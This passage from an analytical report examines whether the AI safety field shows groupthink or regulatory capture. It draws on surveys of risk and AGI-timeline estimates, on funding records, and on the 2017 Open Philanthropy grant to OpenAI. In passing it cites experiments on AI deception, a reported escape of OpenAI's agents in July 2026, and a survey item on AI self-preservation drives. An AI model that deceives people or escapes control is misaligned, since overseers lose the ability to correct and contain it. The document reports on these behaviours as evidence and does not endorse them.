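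Under homophily, we would expect safety researchers to have a narrower range of views than outside experts. Their estimates of the size of the risk seem to be higher, but to span at least as wide a range.

### Timelines

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people depend even more on the wording. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about machines doing every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which sounds like nearly the same event, and the answer was 2116. The format of the question also mattered. People who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away on average, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years implied 34 years.

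The best current figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The Institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

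Nine months earlier, the Institute had asked its panel where AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of how much technologies change society. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Members of the panel have also underestimated near-term progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in an earlier round, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed, though on a different batch of problems.

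Some safety researchers expect events much sooner. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* described a takeoff within a few years, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. But the project's members are less certain than their headlines suggest. In January 2026 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195.

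Forecasters in this circle also tend to change their minds together. In 2025, most of those who publish a date for AGI moved it later, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may have copied one another or reacted to the same new models.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because businesses and governments adopt technology slowly. Late in 2025 they wrote a joint piece with the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology as long as it fell short of strong AGI, and that strong AGI, if built soon, would not. A field that shut out its critics would be unlikely to produce such a piece. It also shows that the two sides disagree more about when very powerful AI will exist than about what it would do.

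Lab employees expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic staff with 10,980 US adults (sample sizes from Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). It found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current job by then. Yet the two groups saw almost the same link between AI doing more of a person's own work and higher unemployment, so they seem to differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to become.

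That 91% is close to unanimity, but every explanation for agreement predicts it. People who expect fast progress apply to Anthropic. Once there, they use its best models all day, and they may hold shares that will be worth more if the optimists are right. They also hear often from Amodei, who leads the workforce through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). The published findings cover all staff and concern capabilities and the economy, so they don't show what the company's safety researchers think about catastrophe. Asking new hires the same questions in their first week and again a year later would help a great deal in telling the explanations apart.

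### What to do

Disagreement over strategy is much angrier, and less of it is expressed in numbers. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. Anthropic favors what it calls a race to the top, in which a careful company succeeds commercially and rivals have to compete with it on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both approaches. They would regulate particular uses of AI and make society more resilient to misuse and accidents, and they argue that restricting who may build AI would concentrate power in a few companies.

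By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, the first two camps had openly split. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on its first day of trading. The protesters, including Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September, demanded a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later co-founded Guidelight, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

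The field's published views include support for the rules that would cost companies the most, which we would not expect under regulatory capture. A ban on self-improving AI would hurt the labs more than almost any other rule, and people in the field have called for one in a bestselling book and outside Anthropic's offices. Experts also discuss capture openly. When the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts on AI's future in 2026, most thought governance was failing, and they named regulatory capture as one of their top concerns.

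The gap might still exist inside the labs. The people who call for a halt under their own names mostly work at MIRI or other nonprofits, or have left a lab, as Coxon had. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a slowdown, which is a lot for employees to ask but less than a ban. Perhaps people who want a ban don't take jobs at labs, or they quit, or they stay and keep quiet. Only the last would be a chilling effect, and we can't distinguish it from the other two using a list of signatures.

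The labs' critics and their staff do seem to agree that AGI should not be built as fast as possible. In the 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers said faster global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% said slower progress would. Field asked a related question, when AGI should be built, and most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Arguments for building it as fast as possible are easy to find among AI researchers in general but rare among people who call their work AI safety.

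### What interviews and fieldwork add

Surveys record opinions but don't show how people came to share them. In an ethnographic study first circulated in 2023, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked at four settings where AI safety people form their views: web forums and career advising, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, so newcomers pick up the field's moral commitments along with its methods. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, draws on their work to describe a dynamic but insular community that developed mostly outside universities and has its own terminology and sources, as well as overlapping funders.

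Ahmed and colleagues convincingly explain how shared premises could spread. But most young fields build forums and training programs, and the paper does not compare AI safety with any other field.

Insiders have made similar complaints. For *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, Euan McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts, who named insularity among the mistakes, along with too much reliance on abstract argument, off-putting messages, neglect of policy, and closeness to the leading labs. Some wondered whether the movement had done more good than harm. Their criticisms also differed in direction, with one section of McLean's list criticizing calls for a pause and another criticizing the field for neglecting governance. People under strong pressure to agree don't usually tell an interviewer that their movement may have done more harm than good. But members are better placed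 than outsiders to notice insularity, so their complaints are also some evidence that the problem is real.

The journalist Celia Ford put the case to a wider audience in the newsletter Transformer, arguing that researchers worried about existential risk had built their own intellectual ecosystem and left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. In the comments, one reader said the criticism was a few years out of date, because training programs now recruit well beyond effective altruism, and asked whether universities would do better in a fair comparison. Another pointed to the UK AI Security Institute's efforts to attract academics. A third, who runs a safety program, agreed with Ford that the community rushes ahead and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

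Disagreement over methods is easier to document. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them, recruiting mainly through one conference that both groups attend. Participants broadly agreed that the field needs more evidence about how AI affects people, but not on how to get it. Many reported tension with mentors, institutions or sectors over their methods. Technical researchers placed less value on studies with human participants and worked across disciplines less often. Several of them criticized their own side's habit of reducing a complicated harm to a single score. The interviewees had volunteered and probably already liked human research, which would make such criticism look more common than it is.

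Silva's data show that published safety research uses a narrow range of methods. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 94% of the 2,182 safety papers relied on automated metrics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. This gap is partly due to Silva's definitions, because the models were told to classify research on harms to people and groups as ethics, and research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk as safety.

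Safety and ethics researchers also seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of coauthor ties joined people in the same camp. If the authors in the network had paired up at random, the share would have been between about 38% and 51%, depending on how one counts those who do both kinds of work. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. This is homophily well above the baseline, but the camps study different problems with different methods, and researchers in different fields don't often write together anyway. Even so, AI safety researchers rarely write with the people best placed to question their premises.

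### Did they believe it before they joined?

People may go into AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous. If so, a high average estimate of the risk among researchers in the field reflects who joined and adds little to the case that the risk is high.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports what an audience thought before the speakers began, using a slightly modified question from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer was in the 40 to 60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The two groups answered more than two years apart, and the Harvard version offered bands instead of asking for a number, but most of a gap that large must come from who chose to attend. Organizations that recruit from such audiences will start with worried people without having to persuade anyone.

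Field found that the experts who worried least were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. He reads this as a gap in education that better explanations could close. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

Whatever agreement selection explains doesn't need to be explained by groupthink or capture. The opinions of people who didn't select themselves into the field are better evidence about the risk, and they are less one-sided than the field's critics suggest. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. However, worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, and 85% of those invited didn't.

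### Agreement on the premises

Researchers in a field can disagree about many things without questioning the assumptions they share. Two safety researchers who put the risk from AI at 5% and 80% would both fund the same research, so they disagree less in practice than their estimates suggest.

Field's survey is the best available check on shared premises. He asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

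| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

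Safety researchers were nearly unanimous on the first statement, while the other two groups answered near the middle of the scale. The three groups hardly differed on self-preservation, a more technical claim about why AI would be dangerous. So safety researchers agreed more firmly that the danger is serious and hard to switch off than they did on one of the main arguments for that conclusion.

However, the sample was tiny. Safety researchers made up about 9% of Field's respondents, or around ten people, and probably only seven of them answered these statements, since all of their averages are multiples of one-seventh. With seven people, an average of 1.29 means that at least five chose "strongly disagree". Most came from Field's own fellowship in Cambridge, so the results are good evidence about that fellowship but weak evidence about the wider field, which has thousands of members.

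Researchers in any field share some premises. Cancer researchers all think tumors are dangerous, and nobody suspects them of groupthink. But anyone who doubts them can check death records, while no AI catastrophe has happened that would let outsiders check the safety researchers' premise in the same way. The case for that premise has to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments on deception or the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and on arguments about systems that don't exist yet. People who find those arguments weak mostly work on something else, and their objections tend to appear where safety researchers don't have to read them.

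## Funding records: who pays for AI safety work and on what conditions

Someone who rejects the premises that AI safety researchers share still needs a salary while working on an alternative. For most of the past decade, the most likely place to ask for one was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. How much this has narrowed the field depends on the funder's share of the money and the conditions it sets. Its share can be calculated, though only from poor figures. The conditions are harder to establish, because funders write few of them down and applicants guess at the rest.

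### How much money, and from whom

There is no official total for AI safety funding. The most complete tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on November 1, which covers thirteen funders. Manifund is one of the thirteen because it runs a website where donors can support public proposals. The table gives the bulletin's figures and the basis for each 2026 estimate.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026, $ million | Basis for the 2026 figure |
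|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A guess, from $130 million or more in grants that it was finalizing in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring materials that it has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its plan to give up to that amount |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 100 | A job posting |
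| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Its published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mixed |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

By this count, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026, even though its own giving will more than double. Almost half of that drop comes from one new donor, the OpenAI Foundation. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62%. The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). So the field's dependence on Coefficient is falling partly because it is coming to depend more on a lab.

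Most of the other growth comes from long-standing donors. The July 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

Some of the other funders also spend Moskovitz's money. Jaan Tallinn used to be the only donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Moskovitz is providing $29.03 million of the $63.13 million in its main 2026 round, or 46%. He also promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which part-time evaluators recommend grants to donors. However, some of Coefficient Giving's money comes from other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts the amount from donors other than Good Ventures at over $200 million that year, out of more than $1 billion for all causes. If other donors also provide a fifth of Coefficient's AI money in 2026, Moskovitz and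 Tuna will provide about 45% of the field's money. If all of Coefficient's AI money is theirs, they will provide about 56%.

A single organization can depend on Coefficient much more than that. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had raised over $30 million in 2025 from a "diverse group" of organizations, five of which it named. A copy of the grant record on Longterm Wiki (2026) lists Coefficient's contribution as $28.7 million over three years, about 95% of $30 million. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists three Coefficient grants in 2026 on its donor page, *Support us*, totaling $26.1 million.

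New donors also tend to rely on the same few advisers. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can vet projects for them. A new hire at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The number of donors therefore overstates how many independent judgments an applicant can get.

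Manifund's total leaves out most government and company money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as philanthropists. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering university teams about $1.5 million each. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. Counting Nvidia's pledge at $50 million a year would lower Coefficient's 2026 share by little more than one percentage point. The labs' spending on their own safety teams, which the total leaves out entirely, would probably lower that share much further.

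Venture capital is hard to compare with grants because an investor may get the money back with a profit. Adding investments to grants would therefore exaggerate how much the funders have given away. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organizations, usually invests up to $5 million in a company but sometimes much more. Macroscopic and Coefficient also buy stakes in for-profit companies.

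### Why the totals disagree

In 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism put the whole field's spending at about $9 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The same overview gives about $46 million for Open Philanthropy alone in 2023. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. The apparent near-quadrupling between 2023 and 2024 may partly reflect a difference in what was counted, because the later figures include computer security and "fieldbuilding" (courses, fellowships and other ways of bringing people in), and the 2023 figure may cover less.

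Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher, at $409 million, because it combines two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for catastrophic risks in general ($85.0 million). Those lists keep changing. The general one shrank by $12 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient moved some grants to another year or category. The lists also omit some large grants, including $160 million that Coefficient announced in July 2026 for an organization called Resolution.

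Coefficient's totals are commitments, so a three-year grant can count in full in the year it is promised. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

Other differences come from classification and guesswork. The *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* post assigned each of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees to one or two causes after a look at its website, and concluded that 86% of the money went to AI. Manifund counts all of the fund's money as AI funding. The July bulletin's compiler estimated about $350 million for Longview in 2026 by doubling the half-year increase in a running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million. By November, the estimate was $200 million.

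None of these choices changes the ranking. Even with Coefficient's own lower figure, it gave about 69% of the philanthropic money in 2025.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and that by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term. It wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, ones that its leaders believed in and had time for. It didn't name the sub-causes, but grantees pieced together a list that included wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds (the question of whether AI systems could matter morally). The list also seemed to cover much of the rationalist community, a network that grew around the forum LessWrong and overlaps with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy apologized to the grantees and said that relying so heavily on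 one funder was a structural risk.

Moskovitz then spent hours answering critics online. He said he had enough money, but each grant also took energy, attention and political influence and caused him stress. He no longer wanted to accept this for work he wasn't convinced about. He thought research on digital minds, for example, would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He hoped other donors would pay for it.

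Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, thought the announcement had misdescribed the change. He argued that when a funder leaves a cause, a group that works on several causes should still be able to get money for the others, but that Good Ventures had blacklisted groups for their associations, however good their other work was. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to be more selective, but couldn't tell when making grants which ones he would regret, so he had to cut broadly. That comes close to conceding Habryka's point. The policy was wider than the announcement suggested, and applicants learned this only because the two men argued about it in public.

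Good Ventures later relaxed this restriction. By October 2025, it was willing to support work on digital minds and to consider more right-of-center AI policy groups, case by case.

### Do the funder's preferences shape what grantees say?

Later in 2024, Habryka made a larger claim, which he labeled partly speculative. He thought that to keep Open Philanthropy's support, a group had to avoid saying weird or controversial things, having any association with the political right, or annoying Moskovitz or his allies. In his view, nobody would state these conditions because they would be embarrassing, and groups that didn't infer them would get less money. He thought a grantee could by then safely criticize OpenAI, but that telling Anthropic it was harmful and should stop was slightly risky.

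Only the remark about Anthropic bears on capture, because a donor whose grantees can't tell a lab to stop is protecting the lab rather than shielding himself from embarrassing grantees.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, responded to claims like these in late 2024. He wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy turned people down were wrong. He said it often liked the work but thought another donor suited it better, and that it advised more than 20 other philanthropists. By his account, it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. He added that several grantees regularly criticized the leading labs, though he thought such criticism was too rare, and that grantees also promoted rules that nearly every lab seemed to oppose.

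When readers pressed him, Muehlhauser confirmed part of Habryka's claim. He agreed that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy. But he said this limit was fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had described, and that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work and too few good proposals. Habryka answered that the other donors hardly mattered, because about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser denied this. In 2025, other donors supplied about a fifth, which is closer to Muehlhauser's position, but Habryka was talking about 2024 and wanted to exclude money the donors would have given anyway.

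Critics of funders often treat a written condition, an unwritten preference and a grantee's guess as the same thing. Good Ventures' announcement was written but too vague for an applicant to check. Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some conservative groups was an unwritten preference, and Muehlhauser's confirmation is good evidence for it. The idea that a grantee would suffer for telling Anthropic to stop was a guess.

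Later funding casts doubt on two of Habryka's guesses. He thought, without much confidence, that Redwood Research couldn't have gotten money from Open Philanthropy if it had tried in 2024. Coefficient has since awarded it more than $70 million over two years. He also thought that a group could lose its funding for criticizing Moskovitz in public. But Moskovitz is helping to fund Lightcone Commons, which was launched by Habryka, one of his harshest critics, and counts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares among its evaluators. Habryka could have been right at the time, since the funder may have changed since 2024, perhaps because of the criticism. Still, a lasting blacklist of critics now looks unlikely.

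If a funder gives few reasons for its decisions, people who depend on it will guess at them, and the cautious ones will assume the worst. Even a wrong guess can keep people silent. Moskovitz, relying on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's own staff felt, accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He said he hadn't intended one and would try to reduce it.

### Conditions in writing

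The Survival and Flourishing Fund has unusually explicit rules about speech. According to Manifund, the fund's organizers don't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. On October 3, 2026, three days after announcing its recommendations, the fund withdrew one because of the recipient's public statements.

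The fund also invited nine outside organizations, only four of which have been named, to give a positive or negative opinion on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. The organizers say that the panel can't veto a grant and that their earlier messages wrongly implied it could. But an applicant can't find out whether a rival advised against their grant. This secrecy gives applicants more reason to censor themselves than the rule about violence does, because they don't know whom to avoid offending.

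Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to help train AI models, offers $5 million for safety research. Startups can apply only if they don't sell AI training data, which presumably keeps the money away from Mercor's competitors. The sum is tiny, but a condition that protects the funder's business is what we would expect from regulatory capture. Similar conditions are hard to find in philanthropic funders' published rules, which mostly protect the funder's reputation or set practical limits, such as where applicants must live.

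### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a Washington group that lobbied Congress to require developers of the most advanced AI systems to obtain licenses. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that its traditional donors wouldn't keep funding it and that it would close unless it found more money within 30 days. It closed. This is roughly what we would expect if funders were shielding the labs.

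Green-Lowe published the rejection letters. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its political skills. It also said that money for lobbying groups was especially scarce, partly because gifts to them get worse tax treatment. Longview said only that it had more promising options. Neither funder gave a score or a benchmark. This alarmed Green-Lowe, who had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in which judges scored applications against public criteria. Without written criteria, he argued, grantmakers can't tell whether they are following their principles or backing work that feels familiar.

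He suspected that research felt familiar to the funders' staff because they had been researchers. He checked the LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies of five AI safety funders and found one definite expert in political advocacy, five people who might qualify, and ten with a little political experience. He counted these as 100%, 50% and 15% of an expert, for a total equivalent to five experts. Using a similar method, he counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers, or almost four for each advocate. He had already estimated that the field employed about three researchers for each advocate working on American AI governance.

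The ratio depends on his weights. If the ten people with a little experience count as half an expert each, it falls to 2.2, and if they count for nothing, it rises to 5.4. Researchers outnumber advocates either way, so the imbalance is probably real. But the census can't show that the imbalance caused the funders' decisions. Perhaps the funders already wanted to support research, for good or bad reasons, and hired people who understood it.

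CAIP also had weaknesses. Another staff member, who shared Green-Lowe's view that advocacy gets too little money, wrote that CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two founding members early. After talking with people who knew the funders, this colleague came to place more blame on CAIP's mistakes.

Capture is the least convincing explanation. MIRI was among those who turned CAIP down, and a group that wants a worldwide halt has no reason to protect a lab from licensing. The case is much better evidence that grantmakers don't explain their decisions, and that people with similar backgrounds make most of them. This is homophily, and possibly groupthink, but we can't be sure about groupthink without knowing what happened in the funders' meetings.

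### Shares in the labs

The same people were giving to AI safety and investing in labs long before either was popular. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor and then became DeepMind's first investor. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The company's announcement also named Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) as investors. All four investors now fund AI safety work.

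In September 2026, people were repeating a figure of $7.7 billion for Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, but it came from a social media post. Who holds the stake matters more than its size. If Moskovitz owns the shares himself, a rule that hurt Anthropic would make him poorer. If a foundation he controls owns them, the rule would reduce the money he can give away but not his own wealth. If he had given them to a charity he didn't control, he would lose nothing.

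Far more money may soon come from Anthropic, its co-founders and its employees. The company listed on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It has pledged 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, to a public-benefit fund, and may give more if it meets certain revenue targets, according to Rao (2026), *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Olson adds that roughly half of the employees take part in donation matching, and that a program for early hires added three dollars for every dollar they gave.

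Little of this money has to go to AI safety. Anthropic, for example, has suggested using its fund to deal with AI's effects on jobs. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic says its shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving. A safety group could presumably use the money to study Anthropic's models but not to lobby Congress for rules on them. The restriction may be meant to reassure people who fear that Anthropic will buy political influence, but it also prevents the fund from paying for the kind of work that could cost Anthropic most.

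Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Berger says that is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The figure comes from a model and covers all causes. If 5% went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than all thirteen funders together expect to give in 2026. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the labs will come to depend on the labs' own valuations.

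Defenders of these donors reply that someone who sells or gives away shares has no private gain left to protect. That is true once the shares have been sold or given to an independent charity, but a donor who has only pledged them may still have a private stake. Suppose a co-founder owns $10 billion of shares and has pledged to give away 80%. A rule that cuts the share price by 10% would cost charities $800 million and the co-founder $200 million. The pledge reduces the co-founder's loss by four-fifths, but most people would still fight hard to keep $200 million.

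In October 2026, Coefficient said that when it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they donate the equity by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. The purpose is to keep their AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies. According to the foundation's account of the arrangement, Coefficient thinks that by the end of 2027 such investments will add up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

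Good Ventures could still benefit indirectly, because it already gives that charity a lot of cash. In August 2026, it gave $212 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If it planned to give another $200 million next year, and the charity received shares worth $150 million in the meantime, Good Ventures could cut its cash gift to $50 million. The charity would be no worse off, and Good Ventures would have $150 million more for its other causes, including AI safety. The rule is new, so this is only a possibility, but outsiders can check over the next few years whether the cash gifts fall as the shares arrive.

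Even a perfect rule on share ownership would leave friendship and admiration in place, and those are enough to cause cognitive capture. Nor would the rule remove the financial dependence of a safety group whose donors are Anthropic employees. If Anthropic's share price halves, the group's budget may halve too, even though nobody in the group owns shares.

Lab investors' grants are better evidence about capture than their holdings. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and Manifund lists speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his funding priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported CAIP more than once. Someone trying to protect an investment in Anthropic would be unlikely to fund these causes, unless he thought such rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more.

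Applicants who distrust all lab money have few other funders to apply to. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and no single donor dominates it. But it expects to direct only about a tenth as much money as Coefficient in 2026, and it doesn't accept unsolicited applications.

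## Grants, careers and policy positions that could favor connected parties

A grantmaker's ties to housemates, spouses and former colleagues at an AI company are harder to give up than a donor's shares in it. The fourth test is whether such ties change decisions, including who gets grants, who gets hired, and which laws safety groups support when the labs have money at stake.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

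The best-documented case is a three-year, $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended for OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab a little over a year old. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other member, and visit about once a week.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

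Open Philanthropy justified the grant by the influence it could bring. It wanted to be close to one of the few companies or labs trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit best. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, but it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It hoped the partnership would lead to more safety research and make it respectable.

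Open Philanthropy had chosen those two labs largely on the advice of its technical advisers, two of whom, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. It didn't say whether they gave that advice, and plenty of people with no ties would have named the same labs in 2017. It also counted the existing relationships as an advantage, because they would help it communicate with OpenAI. OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation before Open Philanthropy published it.

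American tax law bars a private foundation from most financial dealings with its own managers and their close relatives, but it generally allows a grant to a public charity that has one of those managers on its board. The National Institutes of Health is stricter and keeps reviewers from voting on their colleagues' applications. A similar rule covering housemates and future in-laws would have kept Karnofsky out of the decision. Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties but didn't mention anyone stepping aside.

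Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted a safety funder's endorsement more than its money. Commenters in a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, remembered it differently, and one wrote that Sam Altman had been glad to have Open Philanthropy join but wouldn't have minded a refusal.

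They also argued about whether the money sped OpenAI up. One commenter, who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant and would have raised its next round sooner. Another compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with a 1% chance that any ball is a breakthrough. In that model, a lab with $100 million has a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and an extra $30 million raises it to 73%. But OpenAI's founders had pledged up to $1 billion. If OpenAI could have used all of it, the grant would have added almost nothing to that chance.

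Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, but it is much less clear that the board seat achieved anything. OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic. The commenter who had talked to Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter named no decision that Karnofsky changed, and wasn't sure what could legally be shared. In November 2023, the board fired Altman and took him back within days, so even a majority of seats gave less control than the grant's supporters might have hoped.

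The grant doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Open Philanthropy did state a goal specific enough to check, which was to change what OpenAI did through the partnership, but nobody has shown that the grant served OpenAI at the expense of that goal. The evidence on intent also counts against capture, because OpenAI had asked about money for safety research and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal. Cognitive capture is more plausible, since Open Philanthropy admired OpenAI's leaders and took advice from staff who lived with Karnofsky. Homophily is also more plausible, because Karnofsky and his housemates worried about AI before OpenAI existed.

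### Ties to other grantees

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, and Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, sat on Redwood's board. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which hired Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, as its director of strategy. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it.

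The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest, though it accepted $265,000 in 2022.

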